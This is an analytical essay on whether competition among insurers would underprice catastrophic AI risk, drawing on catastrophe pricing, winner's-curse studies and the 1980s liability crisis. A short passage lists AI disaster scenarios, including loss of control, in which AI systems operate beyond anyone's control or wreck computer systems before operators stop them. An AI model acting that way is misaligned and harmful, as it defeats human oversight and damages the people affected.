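# Will competing insurers charge too little for catastrophic AI risk?

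## What it means to underprice a catastrophe

Catastrophe insurance covers rare, very expensive events that tend to hit many people at once, such as earthquakes and hurricanes. Insurers now have to decide whether to sell something similar for artificial intelligence, and at what price. The natural customers are frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. A few insurers already cover ordinary AI failures, such as a chatbot promising a customer a refund the company never offered. An AI disaster is much harder to insure because there is no record of past ones and informed people disagree about the danger.

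When several insurers bid for a risk like that, the one that thinks it least dangerous can offer the lowest price, so the business may go to the insurer that most underestimates the danger. Besides hurting that insurer's shareholders, such a mistake might leave victims unpaid and would mislead the developer about how dangerous its own work is. It isn't obvious what "too low" means for a rare event, so it helps to define it before asking whether competition really has this effect.

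### How an insurer builds a premium

An insurer with a million car policies can predict next year's claims quite closely, since one driver's crash has little to do with another's. An earthquake hits every house in the city on the same night. Cummins and Mahul (2009), in *Catastrophe Risk Financing in Developing Countries*, a World Bank book, break the price of catastrophe cover into parts that allow for this:

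premium = expected loss + expenses + cost of capital

The expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Expenses, which include selling the policy, assessing the customer and handling claims, average about a quarter of the premium across US property and casualty insurers. The cost of capital, or risk load, pays investors for risking their money to cover losses far above average. It is 5% of the premium or less in car insurance, but can be most of the premium for a rare disaster.

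Suppose an insurer promises to pay $1 billion if a particular kind of AI disaster happens this year, and the true chance is 1%. The expected loss is $10 million a year. The $1 billion is the policy limit, the most the insurer will pay however large the harm. Buyers of this much cover usually get it in layers, with one insurer paying the first few hundred million dollars of a loss and others covering losses above that. In this example, the $1 billion is one such layer, and a disaster either uses it up completely or leaves it untouched.

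An insurer that charged only $10 million would break even over many centuries but have nowhere near $1 billion when the disaster happened. It has to hold the money itself, buy reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy from one another), or sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their principal if the disaster happens. All of these are expensive. *The Impact of Climate Change on Catastrophe Risk Model* (Seo and Mahul, 2009) gives a rule of thumb that a reinsurance broker might use: charge the expected loss plus 5% of the limit. In the example, that comes to $60 million. The added 5% could be anywhere from 3% to 12%, depending on the cost of capital that year, so the price for the same risk could range from $40 million to $130 million.

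Catastrophe bonds have been cheaper. Morton Lane and Olivier Mahul estimated from about 250 of them that investors charged 2.69 times the expected loss over the long term, according to StrategicRisk's *Market-based catastrophe risk price found to be 2.69 times the expected loss*. At that multiple, the price in the example would be $27 million. The comparison is fair because new bonds cluster at expected losses of 1% to 3% a year (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond market breadth expands*). The multiple kept falling in the first half of 2026 (Willard, 2026, *As cat bond loss multiples tighten*).

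Underpricing means charging less than the sum of the expected loss, expenses and the cost of capital, judged by what the insurer could have known when it sold the policy. If the expected loss is $10 million, a premium of $20 million would still be too low to cover expenses and the cost of capital as well. The minimum adequate premium changes with the cost of capital, so $45 million might be enough one year and far too little the next. A premium below $10 million would be too low whatever the cost of capital.

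Suppose one insurer believes the chance is 0.3% instead of 1%. How much this matters depends on how it sets its risk load.

| Insurer's estimate of the yearly chance | Expected loss | Premium if the load is 5% of the limit | Premium at 2.69 times expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the true rate) | $10 million | $60 million | $27 million |
| 0.3% | $3 million | $53 million | $8 million |

With a fixed load, the mistake lowers the price by $7 million. With a load that scales with the expected loss, the price drops by 70% and no longer covers even the true expected loss. The second pattern is more likely if insurers price disasters with their ordinary AI methods. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) offers a schematic formula for insuring AI agents. It multiplies severity, probability and exposure by factors for the system's design, its sector and accumulation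 risk (the chance that one event triggers claims on many policies at once), then divides by one minus the profit margin. Any percentage error in the probability therefore produces the same percentage error in the premium. The formula is meant for everyday failures, and the paper, whose lead author works for a company in the AI insurance business, treats catastrophes separately.

Even the fixed load is less of a safeguard than the table suggests. Regulators typically require insurers to hold enough capital for a loss that comes once in 200 years. That standard covers an event with a 1% annual chance but not one with a 0.3% chance, which comes once in 333 years. An insurer that estimated 0.3% and looked at the layer on its own would see no need for capital, and so no reason to charge a risk load. Insurers apply the test to their whole book of policies, which softens the effect, but an estimate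 that is too low can still reduce both parts of the price.

However, uncertainty about a risk pushes its price up. Cummins and Mahul include in the cost of capital an extra charge for the possibility that the insurer has badly underestimated the risk. For hurricanes, Seo and Mahul reckon that equally expert modellers might put the probability of the same event at 0.7%, 1% or 1.3%. For AI, Trout and colleagues list formal catastrophe scenarios among the things that modellers still need to develop. A careful insurer's charge for uncertainty about AI should therefore be large, but it might not survive competitive bidding.

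### Why experience corrects the price so slowly

In most kinds of insurance, underpricing like this wouldn't last, because the insurer would see claims exceed premiums and raise its prices. Insurers usually track this with the loss ratio, which is claims as a percentage of premiums over a period.

A decade without a loss is weak evidence about the rate of a rare disaster. If the true chance is 1% a year, ten years pass without a loss 90% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself ten times). If it is 0.3%, they do so 97% of the time. Someone who began the decade thinking the two rates equally likely should end it at about 52 to 48 in favour of the lower one, and would need around 420 loss-free years to reach 95% confidence. Even at 10% a year, which would make the $60 million premium far too low, there is a 35% chance of a decade without a loss.

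A low loss ratio is weak evidence that a catastrophe price is adequate. If two insurers sell the layer, one for $60 million a year and the other for $8 million, both will have a loss ratio of zero after ten years without a disaster. In the long run, the first would pay out about 17% of its premiums in claims and the second 125%, but nobody can see that in their accounts until the disaster happens. By then the second insurer will have collected at most $80 million, and it will owe $1 billion.

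A huge loss is weak evidence that the price was too low. If the disaster struck in the third year, the careful insurer would have taken in $180 million and paid out more than five times as much, even though its price was right. The Northridge earthquake of 1994 shows how hard it is to judge real cases. Insurance Journal (2001) put the claims at $15.3 billion, close to four times the $3.95 billion that California's earthquake insurers had collected in premiums from 1969 through 1994. *Paying the Price* (Kunreuther 1998) cautions that the payout should be compared only with premiums from around the time of the earthquake, because so few buildings had earthquake cover in earlier years that little premium came in. Telling underpricing from bad luck requires a model of the earthquake risk, which the insurers' accounts don't provide.

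For AI, the record would be even weaker evidence. The calculation above assumes that the danger stays the same for ten years, but Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. Most of a clean ten-year record would therefore come from systems that nobody runs any more. Liability insurance is also often long-tail, meaning that claims arrive years or decades after the insurer sold the policy, so a decade may look clean only because the victims haven't sued yet.

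Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small amounts of cover, spending little on modelling, and waiting for loss data. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this "wait and see" and argues that it can't work for new catastrophic risks. The arithmetic supports this, since the data would take centuries to arrive. He says insurers typically respond by leaving the market or, going by his conversations with them, by asking for premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit. Trout and colleagues propose technical tests as a substitute for loss data, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Such tests could reveal how badly a system can fail long before anyone files a claim, but they are much less help in estimating how often somebody will make it fail that way, which the layer's price depends on.

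### Harm that the premium leaves out

Suppose the disaster in the example would do $100 billion of harm. Even a perfectly accurate premium would reflect only the first 1% of the damage, because the insurer never pays more than $1 billion. The developer would bear the remaining $99 billion until its assets ran out, and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest.

A safety measure that halves the chance of disaster, from 1% to 0.5%, prevents $500 million of expected harm a year but cuts the insurer's expected loss by only $5 million. Even if the insurer noticed the improvement and passed on that whole saving, a developer guided by its premium alone would turn down the measure if it cost $20 million. The developer has other reasons to care, including its own liability above the limit. But once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, further harm doesn't add to what the company stands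 to lose. Lawyers and economists call such a company judgment-proof.

Underpricing the insured layer threatens the insurer's solvency, and an insolvent insurer may not pay victims even the $1 billion they were counting on. It also makes dangerous work cheaper. Trout argues that even a crude premium can restrain how much a company does by making it pay now for a rough approximation of future catastrophic costs. A premium of $8 million instead of $60 million loses most of that effect. By contrast, an insurer can be financially sound even when nearly all the harm exceeds its limit.

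Sometimes an insurer charges nothing for a risk it has taken on. Affirmative coverage names a risk and charges for it, while silent coverage arises when a policy neither names nor excludes a risk, so the insurer may owe money for something it never priced. Competition doesn't cause this kind of underpricing, because insurers aren't bidding for the risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a legal citation invented by an AI tool, which could be treated as ordinary professional negligence under a policy written without AI in mind. Trout and colleagues estimate that silent coverage made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026, although insurers have begun to add exclusions.

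### Which AI disasters an insurer could pay for

Insurers usually call an event a catastrophe once losses reach a few hundred million dollars. People who work on AI policy usually mean something far bigger. Trout and colleagues call it societal-scale risk and set the threshold at roughly $50 billion. Their scenarios are mass-casualty attacks with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons that AI helped someone build or use, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. They judge that private insurers could bear losses in the low tens of billions, though with strain, and that anything much larger would need the government.

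Size can't be the whole reason. In 2009, Seo and Mahul estimated that a once-in-a-century US hurricane would cause about $100 billion in insured losses, and insurers were selling hurricane cover then. But hurricane losses are spread over many property policies, and modellers have studied them since the 1980s. Leung and colleagues list six conditions for an insurable risk: it happens by chance, insurers can assess its probability and size, losses are independent of one another, the maximum loss is bounded, the premium is affordable, and nobody causes the loss on purpose. A flaw in one widely used AI model could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once, so the losses would not be independent, and nobody knows how likely such an event is.

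Of the three scenarios, insurers could probably best cover an infrastructure failure that engineers repair within days, because its cost could stay within the tens of billions of dollars. An engineered pandemic would cost far more. Trout and colleagues cite a figure of over $10 trillion for COVID-19's direct health-related losses in the United States alone. A deliberate release would also fail the condition that nobody causes the loss on purpose. An insurer could pay at most the first part of the losses from such a pandemic.

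Loss of control covers the widest range of harms, from an agent that wrecks some computer systems before its operators stop it to human extinction. A solvent insurer could pay for the wrecked systems. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure extinction, but suggest that covering risks correlated with it may help to control them. That seems plausible to the extent that small accidents and extinction share causes, so that the same precautions prevent both. The premium would still not include the risk of extinction, because no one would be left to file a claim and even an insurer with perfect foresight would charge nothing for it.

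## The winner's curse in insurance

Economists use the term "winner's curse" for the tendency of the winning bidder to be the one whose error did most to help them win. The idea comes from a market in which the highest bid wins, so the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the value. Insurance is another example if a risk tends to go to the insurer that most underestimates it.

### From oil leases to insurance

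In 1971 three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why companies had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. The US government sold the rights by sealed bid. A tract held the same amount of oil no matter which company drilled it, but the companies' estimates of that amount varied enormously. Even if those estimates were right on average, a company would tend to win the tracts it had overestimated and lose the others. A formal model in *On Competitive Bidding* later supported this reasoning for a much wider class of sales.

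Thaler (1988) repeats some of the engineers' figures in *The Winner's Curse*. The highest serious bid for a tract was commonly five to ten times the lowest. In a 1969 sale of Alaskan leases, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million.

Studies disagree about whether the oil companies lost money. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen studied 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969 and found that the companies lost an average of about $192,000 per lease. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used a lower discount rate, changed other assumptions, and found that the companies made a profit. But they calculated that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less. Thaler therefore distinguishes a strong version of the curse, in which the winner loses money, from a mild one, in which it earns less than it expected. Both versions matter in insurance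 because a premium can exceed the expected loss and still be too low to cover the cost of capital.

An insurer is paid to take on a cost, so the lowest bid wins. This causes underpricing only if four things are true. The loss must cost every insurer about the same, and the insurers must disagree about how large it is likely to be. The buyer must choose the cheapest quote. The insurers must also fail to allow for the fact that, if they win, every rival thought the risk was worse.

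Any insurer that sells the $1 billion layer would pay the same claims after a disaster, but the cost of the capital needed to back it differs between insurers. An insurer with few other large risks needs less extra capital than one with many, so the cheapest quote may come from the insurer best placed to take the risk.

### The lowest of several estimates

Suppose the true chance of disaster is still 1% a year and several insurers estimate it independently. Experts on rare events tend to disagree by multiples, so it makes sense to assume a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve. As Capen recalls in AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved*, his team made the same assumption about oil leases because they had seen that pattern in the bids. Suppose also that the median estimate is 1% and the standard deviation is 1 on the natural log scale. About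 two thirds of the estimates then lie between 0.37% and 2.7%. Among four insurers, the highest estimate would typically be eight times the lowest, much like the bids for oil leases.

Let F(x) be the chance that a single estimate falls below x. All N estimates are above x with probability (1 − F(x)) multiplied by itself N times, so

chance that the lowest estimate is below x = 1 − (1 − F(x))^N

Palmowski (2017), in *A Note on VaR for the Winner's Curse*, applies this formula to insurance comparison websites. In the example, a single insurer has an 11% chance of estimating 0.3% or less. The chance that at least one does so is 22% with two bidders, 46% with five and 70% with ten, so with many bidders the winner's estimate is often this low.

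The typical winning estimate depends on the average of the lowest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. That average is −0.56 for two draws, −1.16 for five and −1.54 for ten. Multiplying 1% by e raised to each of these numbers converts them back from logarithms and gives typical winning estimates of 0.57%, 0.31% and 0.21%.

These typical values are the wrong basis for working out how much insurers should charge. Over many such auctions, an insurer's income depends on the mean of the lowest estimate, and the mean is higher because now and then even the lowest estimate is large. If every insurer charges the same multiple of its own expected loss, the winners break even on claims when

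multiple = true probability ÷ mean of the lowest estimate

| Number of bidders | Typical lowest estimate (log standard deviation 1) | Mean lowest estimate (log standard deviation 1) | Break-even multiple (log standard deviation 1) | Break-even multiple (log standard deviation 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57% | 0.79% | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.31% | 0.39% | 2.59 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.21% | 0.25% | 3.97 | 1.56 |

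With ten bidders who each charge their own expected loss, the winner collects about $2.5 million a year on average for a risk that costs $10 million, even though the ten estimates average about 1.65%, well above the true figure. Thaler describes a similar result from an experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson, in which business students bid on jars worth $8. The students' guesses averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01.

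The last column of the table assumes much milder disagreement, roughly what Seo and Mahul expected among equally expert hurricane modellers. Moving from two bidders to ten then raises the break-even multiple by about a third instead of tripling it. The effect of extra bidders also depends on how the quotes are distributed. Palmowski shows that if quotes are spread evenly within a fixed distance of the true cost, the winner's average shortfall can never exceed that distance, so extra bidders soon make little difference.

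The break-even multiples cover only claims, not expenses or capital. If insurers charge 2.69 times their own expected loss, the long-run average multiple on catastrophe bonds, then with five bidders and wide disagreement the winner collects about $10.4 million, which leaves almost nothing for expenses and capital. With ten bidders it collects $6.8 million, less than the expected loss. Adding a fixed 5% of the limit to the expected loss instead greatly reduces the underpricing. With ten bidders, the average winning premium is then about $52.5 million, compared with the $60 million insurers would charge if they knew the true probability.

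### The actuaries' study

The most thorough study of the winner's curse in insurance is by a group of British actuaries, the Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party (2009). They simulated up to ten identical insurers competing for 10,000 identical risks. Each insurer aimed for a loss ratio of 70%, and its quotes varied around the right price of 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest quote always won.

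With one insurer, the average price was 100 and the loss ratio was 70%. With two, the average winning quote fell to 94.39 and the loss ratio rose to 74.2%. With ten, the average winning quote was 84.57 and the loss ratio was 82.8%. No insurer had changed how it set prices, so an insurer that tracked only its own rates would have missed the rise in the loss ratio.

The actuaries also let some insurers price more accurately than others. An insurer whose pricing errors were half the usual size had a better loss ratio but lost business to less accurate rivals, and with many competitors its market share became insignificant. An insurer whose errors were twice the usual size won the most business and had the worst loss ratio. With catastrophes, the worry is that the least accurate insurer could end up holding a large share of the risk.

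The evidence from practice is weaker. The working party collected real household insurance quotes and calculated the loss ratio if customers always took the cheapest. It rose from 60% with one insurer to 97% with 39. A similar exercise for motor insurance gave 90% with one insurer and 123% with 51. The customers' choices were simulated, however, and some of the fall in price may reflect differences in the insurers' costs.

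On a website where insurers bid to cover fleets of vehicles, about 90% of the business went to the lowest bidder. No fleet that drew five or more bids closed above the broker's guide price. Ordinary competition would push prices down even without a winner's curse, and only claims data could show whether these prices fell too far.

The working party also lists HIH, an Australian insurer that undercut the market in public liability cover for years and then collapsed. By its own account, though, HIH cut prices because it needed cash to meet mounting losses. This differs from misjudging the risk, but the two are hard to tell apart from prices alone. Economists have tried to distinguish them using data on American liability insurers.

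The working party also surveyed brokers and received 33 replies. A third said they always placed business with the cheapest insurer, and 60% said they sometimes did. Most collected fewer than five quotes. Just over half said the most expensive quote was typically 50% to 100% above the cheapest. With four quotes, that corresponds to a log standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 0.35, so the mild column of the table is realistic for ordinary commercial risks. For unprecedented catastrophes, the spread could be much closer to that of the oil leases.

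Much of the working party's advice is about reducing uncertainty. The working party tells insurers to compare actual results with expected ones, which it says is easier in lines without catastrophe exposure, where claims arrive quickly. It also warns that an insurer entering a new line is likely to grow fast only where it has underestimated the risk. It suggests that insurers share large risks with each other and pay brokers according to how profitable the business turns out to be. Competition authorities had already taken an interest in both practices.

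### Whether insurers allow for the curse

The table assumes that insurers quote the same multiple however many rivals they face. A rational insurer would instead estimate the likely loss assuming that its quote wins, and raise the quote until winning was worthwhile. Thaler notes that the curse can't occur if all the bidders are rational. Auction theory on its own therefore predicts higher mark-ups and no systematic losses. Bulow and Klemperer, whose work the working party reviews, describe auctions in which extra bidders make everyone so cautious that the winning bid gets worse for the seller. The insurance equivalent would be a price that rises with competition.

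The working party calculated rational mark-ups for two equally well-informed insurers whose estimates are uncorrelated. Each should add a flat charge and change its quote by only 67 cents for every dollar of change in its own estimate. The mark-up should therefore be largest when the estimate is lowest, because a low estimate is the most likely to be wrong. A mark-up set as a fixed share of the limit comes closer to this than one set as a constant multiple of the expected loss, which adds the least when the estimate is lowest.

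Bidders in laboratory auctions generally earn less than rational bidders would. In experiments by Kagel and Levin, which Thaler describes, groups of three to five bidders made about 65% of the rational profit. Groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction, where rational bidders would have earned $4.68. The larger groups bid more aggressively when they should have bid more cautiously.

Dyer, Kagel and Levin ran auctions in which the lowest price won, and construction managers who bid for contracts for a living did no better than students. The researchers suspected that the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked for familiar jobs but didn't transfer to an unfamiliar one. Insurers' experience might likewise not transfer to a new kind of catastrophe. Thaler and Imas (2025), in *The Winner's Curse*, an updated book version of Thaler's work on such anomalies, report that the main findings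 have held up over decades of later research.

Insurers may naturally be more careful when the main uncertainty is a probability, as it is for a catastrophe layer. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compared auctions in which bidders were unsure of a prize's value with equivalent auctions in which they were unsure of its probability. People bid too much when the value was uncertain, but when the probability was uncertain they bid less than theory predicted, and the winners suffered less from the curse. However, the subjects were buying a chance of a gain, and it's unclear whether people selling protection against a loss would be as cautious.

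Even an insurer that understands the problem can't solve it alone. In one of the working party's simulations, one of four insurers raised its prices by 10% to allow for the curse. Its market share fell from 25% to 8%. The price rise should have cut its loss ratio from 78.1% to 71.0%, but the ratio fell only to 75.3% because the insurer still won the risks whose losses it had underestimated most. Thaler points out that an oil company in this position might do best to explain the curse to its competitors, as the Atlantic Richfield engineers did by publishing.

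Insurers in an established market can correct for the winner's curse without understanding the theory. If five of them keep missing a target loss ratio of 70%, they all raise their prices until they hit it, and the problem disappears until a new competitor arrives. A catastrophe layer hardly ever produces the claims that would trigger this correction. The assumption that insurers fail to allow for the curse is therefore much more plausible for rare disasters than for car insurance, and most plausible for a new kind of disaster that nobody has priced before.

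### When insurers share models or share the risk

Insurers' estimates of catastrophe risk aren't entirely independent, because insurers may license the same model or consult the same experts. The working party shows that the cost of the curse shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between insurers' estimates. If ρ is 0.75 in the example of wide disagreement, the estimates differ from one another half as much as they would if they were independent. The typical lowest estimate among ten insurers then rises from 0.21% to 0.46%.

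But most of the uncertainty is now in the part of the estimate that the insurers share. If that part is one standard deviation too low, the estimates cluster around 0.42% and the lowest is typically about 0.19%. All ten insurers are then likely to underprice the risk. Their quotes are also closer together than independent estimates would be, so a buyer or regulator comparing them might mistake the agreement for accuracy. Competition didn't cause the shared error, and telling insurers to allow for the winner's curse wouldn't fix it.

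A single insurer would also rarely take a whole $1 billion layer. In London and in reinsurance, brokers often split a layer among several insurers. If a broker needs three insurers and all get the same terms, the third-cheapest quote sets the price. With ten bidders in the example, the third-lowest estimate is typically 0.52%, compared with 0.21% for the lowest. With five bidders, the third-lowest estimate is the middle one, typically 1%, so the curse disappears.

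This protection depends on the other insurers forming their own opinions. The working party notes that in some markets only a few recognised lead insurers quote, and the rest follow their price. Having fewer competitors helps, but one lead insurer's mistake can then spread to the whole group. Brokers can also weaken the protection by splitting a programme into more layers, so that each layer needs fewer insurers.

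### The extra charge for ambiguity

Surveys of insurance professionals show how large the ambiguity load, the extra charge for an uncertain probability, can be. In *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) asked actuaries to price a warranty on 100,000 computers that would cost $100 each to repair. In one version, either all of the computers failed or none did, which made the risk a small catastrophe with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss and an expected loss of $100,000.

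The actuaries who were told that the 1% figure was reliable gave a median price of about $122,000. Those who were told that experts disagreed widely about it gave a median of about $1.1 million, which would be a fair price for a probability of 11%. Between 14 and 22 actuaries answered each version, so the exact ratio is uncertain. When the computers were described as failing independently, the disagreement among experts only about doubled the price.

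*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) combines these results with surveys of the people who set premiums. Underwriters from 43 companies priced the risk that an underground chemical tank would leak, with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss. On average they asked for about $17,500 when both figures were well established, $27,000 when experts disagreed about the probability, and $32,300 when the size of the loss was uncertain too. Across three kinds of risk, ambiguity about the probability alone raised underwriters' prices by 19% to 54% and reinsurers' prices by 26% to 69%. Only 9% of the reinsurers replied, so their figures deserve less weight.

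According to Hogarth and Kunreuther's summary, Mumpower (1991) suggested in *Risk, Ambiguity, Insurance, and the Winner's Curse* that this charge is a defence against the winner's curse. An insurer knows that its experts may have underestimated the probability of a loss, and that it will get the business if its premium is the lowest. The more ambiguous the probability, the more reason it has to add a surcharge.

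The warranty experiment gives this reading some support. Under standard theory, a risk-averse insurer should charge the same for an ambiguous 1% risk as for a known 1% risk when all the losses come together, because the overall chance of paying is the same. The actuaries charged nine times as much for the ambiguous risk. Fear of the winner's curse could explain the higher price, but so could actuaries' need to justify their prices to underwriters, or managers' concern that they may suffer personally if their company fails. An insurer with no competitors would have both of those motives too. Researchers could separate the explanations by varying the number of rival bidders and checking whether the surcharge grows, but these surveys didn't do that.

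Whatever the reason for it, the charge could offset the curse. The increases that underwriters and reinsurers asked for are about the size of the mark-ups needed when disagreement is mild, which range from 15% with two bidders to 56% with ten. They are far too small when disagreement is as wide as in the oil leases, where the mark-up needed is 159% with five bidders and 297% with ten. The actuaries' ninefold price would be more than enough in either case.

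But the respondents were pricing hypothetical risks and weren't competing with other insurers. The surveys also report averages and medians, while the lowest quote wins an auction. If insurers add ambiguity loads of different sizes, those with smaller loads are more likely to win, as are those with lower estimates of the risk. The load protects the winner only if nearly every bidder adds it.

Some insurance professionals responded to ambiguity by refusing to quote. Six actuaries returned their questionnaires saying they wouldn't insure the risks, and all six had received versions with ambiguous probabilities. In interviews, reinsurers said they would probably still cover an unfamiliar risk, or one that experts disagreed about, though perhaps at a higher price, but they tended to decline at any price if they suspected they were missing important information. Refusals could make the curse worse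 for the insurers that remain, since those that drop out are likely to be the most worried. If enough insurers refuse, though, there may be no auction.

### The parallel claim about AI developers

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, applies the winner's curse to the companies that build AI, citing van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung. He argues that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the risks, because they are the most willing to push ahead. This claim concerns which companies build the most dangerous systems, so it could be true even if insurers priced every policy correctly. The mechanism also differs, because developers compete on speed and capability, and a cautious one may fall behind without anyone comparing quotes.

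The winner's curse and developers' optimism could reinforce each other. Trout recommends compulsory insurance partly to counter that optimism, since developers would have to pay the premium now. This works only if the insurer's estimate of the risk is more accurate than the developer's. A developer that can choose its insurer has reason to take the lowest quote, which would tend to come from the insurer that comes closest to sharing its optimism. Trout expects that insurers will need to pool their capacity to cover losses this large, which would leave the developer with no cheaper insurer to choose.

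## Price cutting in liability insurance in the 1980s and 1990s

American insurers sold liability cover to businesses at falling prices in the early 1980s, then raised prices steeply a few years later. Each year they had to report how much they expected to pay for that year's accidents, and correct the figure as claims came in. Economists have used these corrections to work out which insurers had charged too little and to investigate why, since a low price alone doesn't show whether an insurer misjudged the risk or, like HIH, needed the cash.

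### The liability crisis

General liability insurance pays when a business injures people or damages property, for example by selling a defective product. Cummins and Danzon (1997), in *Price, Financial Quality, and Capital Flows in Insurance Markets*, report that American insurers' premiums for it hardly grew in the early 1980s, then rose by more than 70% a year in both 1985 and 1986. Buyers also had to accept larger deductibles, lower limits and new exclusions, so the rise in premiums understates the change. In a survey of large corporations, the median price of basic cover rose by 54% between 1985 and 1986. The median price of excess cover, which pays only for losses above the basic policy and so works much like a catastrophe layer, rose by 214%.

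The general liability losses that insurers reported more than tripled between 1983 and 1987. A growing share came from corrections to old estimates for policies sold years before, which made up about 12% of reported losses from 1980 to 1983 and 24% in 1985. Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, used the corrected estimates to recalculate the industry's margins after expenses and claims. They found that margins shrank every year from 1979 to 1984 and were negative for 1983 and 1984. About 32 American property and liability insurers a year became insolvent from 1984 to 1990, up from about 10 a year between 1969 and 1983.

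Insurers call a market soft when prices are low and cover is easy to get, and hard when prices are high and cover is scarce. The alternation between the two is called the underwriting cycle. *Are Underwriting Cycles Real and Forecastable?* (Boyer, Jacquier and Van Norden, 2012) reviews literature that identifies six or seven such cycles in the United States since 1950, lasting six or seven years on average.

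Some of the price swing in the 1980s was a sensible response to interest rates. A general liability claim takes about five years to pay on average, and the insurer invests the premium in the meantime. A $100 claim due in five years costs $62 today if the insurer earns 10% a year, and $75 if it earns 6%. Interest rates rose in the early 1980s and fell in the middle of the decade, so a careful insurer would have cut its prices and then raised them even if the risk had stayed the same. Cummins and Danzon think that lower interest rates, higher expected claims and the return of margins to normal levels explain most of the price rises of 1985 and 1986. This doesn't settle whether insurers could have known before the crisis that their prices were too low, or were unlucky.

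### Why prices might rise and fall

Economists have offered several explanations of the cycle, and only some of them involve mistakes or recklessness.

Ralph Winter and Anne Gron developed a theory in which shocks to insurers' capital drive the cycle. Raising capital from outside investors costs insurers more than keeping their own profits, so after large claims use up capital, they sell less cover at a higher price. Profits then rebuild the capital until the industry has more than it needs, and competition pushes prices down again. In this theory, a low price is not necessarily too low, because plentiful capital makes a risk cheaper to carry. The evidence is mixed. As Cummins and Danzon point out, Winter's results fit the cycles before 1980 but not the crisis of the 1980s. Gron's results fit lines that pay claims quickly, such as fire insurance, but not general liability. Insurers also raised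 unprecedented amounts of new equity in 1985 and 1986, so outside capital can't have been very hard to get.

Cummins and Outreville argued in 1987 that delays could make insurers' reported profits rise and fall in cycles even if every insurer makes good use of the data it has. Insurers set next year's prices from claims data that are already a year or two old, regulators may take months to approve a change, and policies run for a year. Prices therefore reflect past conditions, and each year's accounts mix policies sold at different times.

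The winner's curse is another possible explanation for the price cutting. It fits liability insurance well because the true cost of claims takes years to emerge. Harrington and Danzon expected new insurers to be most vulnerable, since established ones have had time to learn to add a margin for it.

An insurer might also understand the risk and charge too little anyway because it wouldn't bear the whole loss. This is the weak solvency incentive. If a few insurers underprice for this reason or because of the winner's curse, they can make careful insurers charge too little as well. An established insurer has spent money finding and checking its customers and expects to earn that back when they renew. If a rival undercuts it, matching the low price for a while may cost less than losing the customers, even when the price is below the long-run cost of the cover.

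The explanations differ in what they predict about individual companies:

| Explanation | Why prices fall | What should distinguish the insurers that cut prices most |
|---|---|---|
| Capital shocks | Capital is plentiful | Nothing in particular |
| Delays in data and regulation | Prices reflect old claims | Nothing in particular |
| Winner's curse | Some insurers underestimate claims | Poor information |
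| Weak solvency incentive | Some insurers would leave large losses to others | Little to lose from insolvency |

### How an insurer can profit from charging too little

Suppose an insurer has $100 million of its own money and sells the $1 billion AI layer for $8 million a year, knowing that the chance of disaster is 1% a year. In 99 years out of 100 it keeps the $8 million. In the other year it pays out all $108 million it has and leaves $892 million of the claim unpaid. Because of limited liability, its owners lose only the $100 million they put in. Ignoring expenses, they can expect to make about $6.9 million a year by selling cover with an expected cost of $10 million. They would expect a profit at any price above about $1 million.

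Now suppose the company is also worth another $500 million as a going concern, because of its reputation and the customers who renew every year. Insolvency would destroy that value too, so the owners would need at least $6.1 million a year. Economists call this franchise value. It works like extra capital at stake, so an insurer with a high franchise value has reason to charge a proper price.

Harrington and Danzon express this in a formula:

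value to owners = q × m − C(q) − (1 − F) × A

Here q is the number of policies and m is the expected margin on each after the cost of capital, counting only the claims the insurer survives to pay. C(q) is the cost of running the business, F is the probability that the insurer survives, and A is its franchise value. In the model, an insurer with no franchise value puts up no capital. As A rises, the insurer holds more capital and charges more. If a flood of claims on old policies, for example, destroys much of A, the most profitable price drops sharply. The owners have little left to protect and may as well "go for broke", selling as much as they can and hoping that claims stay low.

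Buyers could stop this price cutting by refusing to deal with weak insurers, but many can't easily judge an insurer's finances, and some have little reason to try, partly because guarantee funds pay the customers of insurers that fail. Most American states created such a fund after 1969, according to Harrington's *Public Policy and Property-Liability Insurance*. In nearly all of them, the surviving insurers pay the claims after a failure, in proportion to the premiums they collect in the state. A reckless insurer therefore pays no more than a careful one of the same size, and its customers can take the lowest price knowing that somebody else will pay if it fails. The funds' charges to insurers averaged $37 million a year from 1969 to 1983 and $492 million a year from 1984 to 1990.

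Even without a guarantee fund, a buyer of liability insurance may not care whether its insurer can pay, because if the insurer fails and the buyer can't pay either, the loss falls on the victims. For very large risks, this matters more than guarantee funds, most of which paid no more than $300,000 per claim when Harrington wrote. An AI developer buying a $1 billion layer would get almost nothing from such a fund. A developer with plenty of assets would therefore want an insurer that could pay, while one that a disaster would bankrupt anyway might care mainly about the price.

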